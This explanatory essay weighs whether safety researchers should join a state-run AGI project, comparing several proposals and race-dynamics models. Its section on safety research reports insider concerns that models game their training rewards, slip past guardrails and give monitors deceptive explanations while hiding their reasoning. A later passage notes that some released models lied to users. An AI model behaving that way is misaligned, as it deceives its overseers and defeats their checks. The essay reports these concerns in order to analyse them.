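# Whether safety-minded AI researchers should join a government-run AGI project

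## The choice and the people who face it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, such as writing software, designing drugs and doing AI research. Private firms are the closest to building it. Since 2024, several authors and one US congressional commission have proposed that a government take charge of the work, roughly as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Such a programme would need people who know how to keep advanced AI under control. Many of those people think AGI could be a catastrophe, and some think it could end human life, so an invitation to help build it would put them in an awkward position.

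A frontier company is a private firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. A state project is a programme in which a government directs the building of AGI, either in its own laboratory or through companies under contract. Governments already spend heavily on AI without directing anyone to build AGI, and that spending alone does not count as a state project. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that US federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy leads the mission, whose 278 projects use AI to speed up scientific research.

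The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, falls outside the definition too. The announcement, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), gives the Force the task of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It does not list training models among the Force's tasks. Four officials run the Force alongside their other posts, and Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. In late 2026, researchers in the United States, at least, are therefore mostly preparing for a possible offer rather than responding to one.

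### What safety researchers do

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is a problem because developers train modern models on examples and rewards instead of writing goals into them directly, and what they end up rewarding may differ from what they intended. Safety research includes alignment, other ways of keeping advanced AI controllable, and the measurement of its dangers.

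Some safety researchers work on training methods. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A capable enough model may learn to get high scores by fooling the scorer instead of doing the job. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. Two of their worries stood out, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One was that reinforcement learning can teach advanced systems to game their rewards and get around their guardrails. The other was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and that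 the most advanced internal ones reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers who work on training try to fix such problems by changing what the reward measures, training again, and checking whether the model has become more honest or just harder to catch.

Others test models for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model could break into computer networks, for example, testers build an imitation network with planted weaknesses, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and run it many times. They then compare its success rate with a threshold the developer set in advance, above which the model needs stronger protections. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or give the model enough time, so a careful tester treats a low score as a lower bound on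 what the model can do.

A third job is incident investigation. When a model has done something nobody wanted, researchers read the logs of its actions and any written reasoning it left, and put the events in order. They then try to reproduce the behaviour, making small changes until they find what triggers it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on AI legislation, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong. Safety researchers work on the first two, but someone else usually decides whether to hold a model back. Much of the argument about joining a state project depends on how much a researcher can influence that decision.

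These researchers work in four kinds of place. At frontier companies, they get access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and a chance to object before a release. Independent evaluators test models or investigate incidents from outside the developer. A well-known example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Evaluators can publish criticism that a company's staff might have to keep to themselves, but they depend on developers for access. Amodei wants companies to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but they mostly study smaller models or ones already on the market. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test other organisations' models and advise ministers. A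 state project would be a new kind of employer for all of them, because it would have a government's authority and also build the AI itself.

### Why developers hurry

Racing means developing faster and with less care because a rival might get there first. It can happen even when both rivals would prefer to go slowly. Say Ana and Ben run rival AI companies. Each has a model ready, and each company's safety team wants two more months of tests. Each would wait if the other did, but if Ana waits alone, Ben takes her customers.

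An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. If both wait, the outcome is worth 3 to each of them. If both release now, it is worth 1 to each. If only one releases, that one gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be Ana's estimate of the probability that Ben will wait. Waiting is then worth 3*p* to her, and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, waiting is worth 1.2 and releasing is worth 1.4, so Ana releases a model she would rather have tested. Ben reasons the same way about Ana and releases too. Neither is reckless, but both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. They needed some assurance about each other, such as a law that held both of them to the two months.

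A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, and it can use part of that time for caution. With a lead of four months, Ana could spend two on tests and still release first. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when it delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved over 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and asked Congress for rules that would slow every developer, as one would expect from someone in Ana's position. He also admits a drawback of having a lead, writing that the company in front can pull the others towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

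A state project would change who is racing whom. Ana and Ben might work for the same employer and have no reason to hurry because of each other. But a foreign government could take Ben's place as Ana's rival, and she would probably trust it less than she trusted him. Amodei seems to feel this kind of rivalry himself. In his essay, he asks for a slower pace but still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

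### The question, and what it leaves aside

A government asks a researcher to help build AGI, which she already believes could be catastrophic. The question is whether accepting would make a good outcome more likely than the best other thing she could do with the same years. Her salary, her patriotism and her family's feelings about moving will also reasonably influence her decision, but they don't help answer this question.

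People are already arguing loudly over whether a state AGI project should exist. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs can't be left in control of it. Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always with the same argument that powerful technology requires it.

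A researcher can agree with either Thierer or Ackerman and still not know whether to take the job. If she sides with Thierer but Congress funds the project anyway, the project will still hire someone to run its tests, and she may think it had better be her. If she sides with Ackerman and thinks public control is overdue, she may still judge that the project has plenty of capable applicants, that the evaluator she works for has hardly any, and that she should stay where she is. The policy question is which arrangement is best for everyone, but her own decision depends on what difference one more person would make to an arrangement that already exists or is likely.

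The main argument for joining is that, if the state will build AGI anyway, a safety-minded researcher might bring more caution to the project than whoever would take the job instead. But states may race harder than companies do, because a government can see losing as a threat to the nation. A state project would probably also be less open than a company, so outsiders would see fewer of its mistakes and the researcher would be less free to disclose them. And it would draw some of its staff from the independent bodies that check developers' work, leaving fewer people to do the checking.

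People have already used the argument for joining to justify working at AI companies. Amodei writes that the question of whether to work in AI at all troubled him as early as 2016, and that he came to think the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology. He co-founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. He says this works partly through competition for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This requires several employers competing for the same people, and a state project that absorbed the main companies would have few domestic rivals left to pressure or copy. A researcher who joined it would therefore have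 to rely much more on what she could change from inside.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more basic complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. If careful people can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, then it matters a lot who does the work. But if nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than its makers, a careful person may do her job well and still speed up a project that was going to fail.

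### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI research, the work that a state project would want to take over, is getting faster. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to later OpenAI figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

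These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, and the results are uneven. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users, and people often had to correct work that looked finished. OpenAI also says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Still, if its target date is roughly right, a researcher who wants to influence those decisions has perhaps a year or two to decide where to work. She may also become easier to replace, since OpenAI expects an automated researcher to do safety work too.

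People inside the companies have meanwhile begun to say in public what they used to say in private. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, recount that on 9 September Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that this time key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. The episode therefore involved both of the usual ways to object to an organisation, arguing from inside (voice) and leaving (exit).

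Objections like these have some force in a company because it needs its staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin attributes part of their success to companies' fear that employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. It is much less clear whether a government would have the same fear.

By 24 November the Axios sources were debating whether the companies should ever release future models, and whether they should keep training new ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training halted. Two dozen sources are too few to show how common either view is among thousands of staff. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that never releasing a model does not by itself make it safe, which would also be true of a model that a government kept in its own laboratory.

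## Finding out what kind of state project is on offer

Most people who propose a state AGI project compare it to the Manhattan Project. The comparison tells a researcher very little about the job. It could mean working in a guarded desert laboratory or staying at her current workplace under a government contract. The White House has even used it for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science. To judge whether a project would be careful, she needs to know who commands it, who employs the staff, who decides how fast it goes, and what work she would do.

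Five proposals cover most of the range of possible state projects. The Foundation for American Innovation published the earliest, Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, in May 2023. Hammond wanted the US government to make the leading AI companies cooperate on safety, and to build secure data centres where they would train their riskiest models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, popularized the idea in June 2024 with *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main claim is a forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than any person), whether people like it or not.

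In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The Commission also wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Ana and Ben would both have preferred not to race, but racing was the purpose of the programme the Commission proposed.

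*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the practical side of a state project. Harris and Harris, who run a firm called Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing over 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They set no launch date, but warned that the United States might have to start building a secure data centre within months.

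Of the five, only Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes sharing control between countries. It includes a draft treaty. Its author calls the paper unfinished and has become more hesitant about the idea since writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### Who commands it and who pays the staff

Hammond would require company leaders to join a public-private venture overseen by civilian officials in the Department of Energy or NIST, the federal standards agency. Aschenbrenner expects the national security agencies to take over, because he thinks superintelligence will at first be mainly a weapon and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He thinks researchers might end up working for the military, but that a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government is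 more likely. The Pentagon would then deal with that venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a project, and concluded that it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running frontier AI research from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have the companies build the AI and limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

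A researcher on the project would probably still be employed by a company, even if the US government directed the work. If she already works at OpenAI or Anthropic, she may never get a job offer. Her employer would sign an agreement with the government, and she would have to decide whether to stay. Someone at an independent evaluator would get a more explicit invitation, perhaps from a contractor that needed people to run its tests.

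Forethought would also have companies build AGI, but under a group of governments. Its model is Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would hold 15% between them, and other countries and investors would hold the rest. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies' shares would carry no votes.

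Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major ones, such as which company gets the contract or when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. If all the equity carried votes, the United States' 52% and the other founders' 15% would total 67%, which is barely enough. The United States would therefore need nearly all of its eight partners, or support from countries that joined later. Its 52% would also let it block any major decision.

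A researcher should check which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list doesn't include pausing a training run, so Washington might be able to order or refuse a pause by itself. However, the treaty would let a supermajority agree on a safety policy that development would have to follow, and that policy could cover pauses.

### Who sets the pace

The Commission and Aschenbrenner both want speed. Aschenbrenner thinks whoever leads the project will have to build AGI fast and put the economy on a wartime footing, though he also thinks a government could give up part of its lead to work on safety. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence by 2030.

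Hammond's proposal would slow some companies down, though its name could give a researcher a different impression. He sorts research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work as they pleased. For medium-risk work, such as models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centres cut off from other networks.

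But Hammond also wants the government to build models far more powerful than companies can afford, including some that people have reason to think are dangerous. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 such runs. He argues that a government could learn what powerful models do years before anyone could profit from selling them. He admits that one of these runs might accidentally produce a superintelligence. If alignment turns out to be as hard as the pessimists think, he says, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting everything down. A researcher who thinks those two outcomes are about equally likely would want a lot of say over the project's training runs before joining.

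Harris and Harris want the United States to hold back China's progress and protect its own research from theft before pushing on towards superintelligence. They want several leaders, each responsible for a different kind of risk, to sign off on the most dangerous training runs. But they also think the race is already on and want the country to keep its lead "by any means necessary". It's hard to know which of these commitments would take priority if the project were behind schedule and the security work unfinished.

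Who pays for the project would also affect its pace. Harris and Harris expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. They doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, so they suggest letting private investors profit from models that are safe to sell. Those investors would presumably want models they could sell soon.

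Forethought's proposal goes furthest in the other direction. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^27 computing operations unless the organisation approved them, so it would have no rivals inside the group and some room to slow down. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The author suspects that the United States might not accept this, and offers a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

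### What the work would be

Safety researchers would probably find Hammond's project the most appealing. He wants to fund interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, on a scale that companies have little reason to pay for. He also wants researchers to deliberately train models to behave badly and see how they fail, which he considers too risky for a private firm. Independent groups such as Redwood Research would have a large say over research priorities and might run the project.

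Aschenbrenner describes a harsher workplace. Alignment would be part of the job, but staff would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring in secure rooms, and "reduced freedom to leave". He thinks those asked to join will have a duty to serve. He also expects the life to be bearable, since the same small circle of people would be there, still talking about AI all weekend.

The vetting could keep some people out. Harris and Harris describe checks on researchers' travel and where their families live, followed by monitoring that could include handing over personal phones. They say a large share of researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, and they worry that Beijing could pressure relatives still in China. They would expand a scheme that lets foreigners work at US national laboratories, but they still expect the project to turn some good people away. The president could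 issue an order letting companies dismiss staff who failed the checks.

Harris and Harris are also the plainest about what the AI would be for. A main goal would be "denial capabilities", which seems to mean tools for holding back rival states, though they blacked out part of the description. They think a project can be protected only if it is combined with offensive operations against its adversaries from the first day. They want AI that people can control partly because a weapon is useless if it behaves unpredictably. A researcher who taught such a system to follow its instructions would therefore make it both safer and more effective as a weapon. Some researchers would accept that because they think an unreliable weapon is worse, while others would refuse to work on any weapon.

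Forethought would have the organisation test its models for loss of control and for help with biological weapons, and limit what values its AI could have, for example by ruling out loyalty to a single country or person. The author thinks this kind of project would find it easier to hire the best Americans, since some might not want to work for their own government alone.

### How a government could start one

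The easiest route to a state project is a contract. Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, six of the biggest AI developers, already have defence contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). This is ordinary procurement, in which the Pentagon pays to use models that the companies built for their own reasons. It would become a state project if the government paid a company to build AGI and officials directed the work. The change might not be announced, and staff might notice only that a government official had started coming to meetings about the next training run.

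A merger of AI companies would be easier to notice. Aschenbrenner expects Western companies to merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and cites as precedent the voluntary safety commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023. He thinks Congress would have to get involved too, because trillions of dollars would be at stake.

The government could also compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act lets the president make private companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth's Pentagon threatened to use it on Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for two purposes. A senior defence official told Axios that the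 aim would be to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without safeguards.

Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security told DW that using the Act like this would be an "unprecedented" way to control an AI company. Telling a developer to change what its product will do is different from telling a factory to make ventilators for the government first. Anthropic could have challenged such an order in court, but the threat still matters to safety staff because the government aimed it at the kind of limit they help set.

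The president's power under the Act to put defence contracts first does not cover employment contracts, so a researcher whose employer had to take the work could still resign. Any limit on her leaving would have to come from somewhere else, such as the terms of a security clearance or a contract she had signed.

Outright nationalisation would probably need approval from Congress. In 1952 President Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills without it, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

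### How things stand in December 2026

No government appears to have announced a state project to build AGI. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a state project. The deadline for some of these predictions is 2028, so those may yet come true.

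The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that both governments are increasing their oversight of AI, but treats full state control as an open question in both countries. A state can also increase its control over researchers without announcing it. In 2025, Harris and Harris cited reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports, and that a provincial Communist Party committee was screening people who wanted to invest in the company.

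A government AGI project probably couldn't be kept secret, even though Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the energy use of a superintelligence data centre would reveal it to foreign governments. If China would notice it, American journalists probably would too.

Several existing programs could be mistaken for a state AGI project. The most likely is the Genesis Mission, because the Department of Energy leads it and AI developers supply some of the computing power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote in Townhall in November 2026 that several developers had committed $2.4 billion worth of computing. He wants the president to direct the mission toward curing cancer before the end of his term. A researcher could work on that without deciding whether to help build AGI. Still, Hammond looked to the Department of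 Energy to oversee his project, as did Harris and Harris for theirs, so a government that changed its mind about running an AGI project could start there.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between the government and companies that remain private. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Thayer says in Townhall that each developer also agreed to take third-party evaluators into its laboratories. He prefers the accord to years of rule-making by agencies that move much more slowly than the technology. The accord may create jobs for safety researchers, but they would check the companies' work while the companies still decided what to build.

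The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced five days later, could matter more in the long run. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists the other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should have. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

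That report may show whether the administration is considering a state project. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is also the main argument for a race. But an official who believes this might prefer to leave the companies alone, since they are already ahead.

The administration has also made federal job advertisements harder to interpret. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that an order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, but doesn't create a new technical category. A post in a federal super intelligence office could therefore involve ordinary AI work, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

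Government testing bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are easier to tell apart from other state projects. A researcher there can influence AGI without building it, but only while developers or the law give her access to the models.

### Who wants nationalisation

Calls for public ownership grew louder in the second half of 2026, but the people making them want quite different things. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the government should take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, so that AI serves democratic values instead of corporate profits.

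In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies without waiting for a market failure and without paying their owners. He was replying, three days later, to readers who had taken his October column for a bailout plan. He argues that the government can use the Defense Production Act to do this. But the power Axios describes, to push contracts to the front of the queue, falls well short of taking a company away from its owners, so his plan would probably need a new law.

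Some people on the right have warmed to the government owning shares in companies. Mike Masnick mocks them in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), because they used to call Democrats socialists. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports calls for the government to take a bigger part in managing computing power and electricity. The precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that took over hydroelectric power in part of the American South. Kim also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk. Many safety researchers might prefer golden shares to a state project, because they would not put the government in charge of building anything.

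OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two acceptable ways to control AI in an October memo to staff, according to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor" în cursa AI*. One was an independent global authority that supervises developers, and the other was a single collaborative laboratory for the whole world that would do all the research and release all the products. The second is close to Forethought's plan, but it would include more countries, and he mentioned no American majority.

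Others want nobody to build it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress agreed with her, researchers would have no project to join.

### Five questions to ask

A researcher approached by a recruiter can ask five questions to find out what kind of project is on offer. The recruiter should be able to answer most of them without breaking secrecy rules, and a refusal would also be informative.

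1. Will the project train new frontier models? If it only tests other people's models, or uses them for science, it isn't a state AGI project, whatever its name. If it buys finished models from companies, it is ordinary procurement.

2. Who can stop a training run, and who can overrule that person? She should ask for the job title. A Department of Energy official, a general, a company's chief executive and a vote among nine governments would make four very different projects.

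3. Who will sign her employment contract, and what happens if she resigns? If the employer is a company under contract, she may keep something like her present rights. If she will need a clearance and have to live at a secure site, she should find out which restrictions would follow her after she left.

4. What do the founding documents say about speed? A law that told the project to beat China by a certain date would commit it to the Commission's kind of race. A ban on rival training runs at home would give it some room to slow down, at least until a foreign competitor caught up.

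5. Who will use the first finished model, and for what? Hammond's project would study its most dangerous models to learn how they fail. The one that Harris and Harris describe would use its models against rival governments, possibly before anyone outside knew that they existed.

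## Estimating whether a state project would be more cautious

Suppose the recruiter answers all five questions, and the offer is for a real state project that would merge the leading American AI companies and put an official in charge of the pace. The researcher's work would help this project succeed as well as make it safer, so she needs to guess whether it would build AGI more carefully than the companies would separately.

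People who favour a merger argue that a state project would be more cautious because the companies inside it would stop competing with each other. The project would also pool their chips, so it could develop AI faster than any of them could alone, and the United States would get further ahead of China. It could then use part of that lead to work on safety when development became most dangerous.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that America could "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He had in mind something like six extra months of alignment research during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems would rapidly improve AI. He thought this would be possible with a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months.

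In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question every part of the argument. They think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, in large part because they fear concentrated power. They also doubt that a merger would do much to stop AI from escaping human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they admit is lower than many people's estimates. A researcher who thinks the risk is much higher should care more than they do about whether the project would be careful.

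### Rivalry between the companies

A merger would end the race between Ana and Ben by giving them the same boss. Hadshar and Davidson agree that there would be less racing between Western developers, but possibly not a lot less. Teams inside one project can still race each other. A government powerful enough to merge the companies could presumably regulate them instead, for example by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trained a much more capable model. That would give Ana and Ben the assurance they lacked without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation is hard, especially in such a young field. The case for a merger is stronger if regulation fails.

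Competition can also make companies more careful. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or look for faults in each other's models. They may build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A merged project would have less reason to do any of this.

Customers don't seem to reward safety very well, though. Readers who debated the article with one of its authors pointed out that hardly any customers had cared when OpenAI's safety team broke up. In 2025, after several companies had released models that lied to users, one of these readers admitted switching to such models because they were more capable. Customers would have even less evidence against a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully. The author became more worried about racing, but still thought that two projects were probably better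 than either one or six.

Another reader argued for having fewer projects because every attempt to build AGI might produce a system that nobody can control, and one such system could be enough for a catastrophe. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. But the chances aren't independent, because the companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If their methods would all work or all fail together, five companies would be no more dangerous than one.

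Good results can spread too. If one company found a way to align advanced AI, the others would have no excuse for saying it was impossible. If one caught its model scheming, the others would have a reason to check their own. The author who took part in the debate expected that for the next few years this effect would outweigh the danger of extra attempts, but thought the danger might become greater once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

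### Whether the lead over China would grow

Pooling chips would probably speed up American research, but Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the American lead over China might not grow. China might respond by merging its own AI companies, and might do it better. One big project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies and produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

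A project could lose its lead overnight if someone stole its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. A single project would be easier to guard than several companies, and it could get help from the government's best security staff. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might try harder and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies if it wanted to. One of their critics replied that several companies would be only as secure as the least secure one.

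Historical examples are weak evidence about whether merging research efforts speeds them up. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it, so the government was starting a field rather than merging one. Fusion power is perhaps a closer comparison. Many groups worked on it in the 1960s, and progress slowed after funding concentrated on one type of reactor. But some people think funders concentrated on one design because fusion had turned out to be so difficult, rather than the concentration causing the slowdown.

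A slow, bureaucratic project would have some appeal for a safety researcher. If procurement rules delayed American AGI by six months, alignment researchers everywhere would have six more months to work. However, the project would not spend those months on tests, and China could use them to catch up.

A longer lead would help only if the project was willing to use some of it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson think that, even with a longer lead, slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder for a project the government founded to beat China. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, although many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb.

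### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners, so when *μ* is large, a highly capable team can win without taking risks.

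Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in AI in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

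Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. So it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

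*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

A national merger reduces the number of teams, but it probably raises the average enmity between them. A company's leader would dislike losing to another domestic company, but might be horrified by losing to a rival government. Merging the companies removes the milder rivalry and leaves the bitter one, so the average rises even if nobody's feelings change. It would rise further if officials spent years telling everyone that China must not win.

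Under the formula, a merger lowers the risk unless enmity rises enough to offset the smaller number of teams. Let *μ* be 1, and suppose that four American companies and one Chinese developer have an average enmity of 0.4. Then *en* is 2, *s* is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. After the American companies merge, there are two teams. If enmity stayed at 0.4, both would take full precautions. At 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 37.5%, and at 1 it would be 50%, the same as before the merger.

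The merger looks worse if there are few companies to begin with. With two American companies, one Chinese developer and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 17%. If the two companies merged and enmity rose to 0.8, the chance would be 37.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they mention joint projects between nations as a way to reduce enmity. A purely American project would reduce the number of teams but not the worst enmity, which is between the US and China. Including China could reduce that enmity too.

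They also work out what happens when every team can see every other team's capability. Call the gap between the best two teams *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so its own AI would work with less than that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), and the most safety the leader can afford is

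*s* = *Δ* / *e*.

This adds enmity to Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead. A bigger lead allows more caution, but more enmity allows less. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a merger widens the lead to 0.4 but raises enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

In the model, having fewer teams isn't always safer. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (a high *μ*), only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

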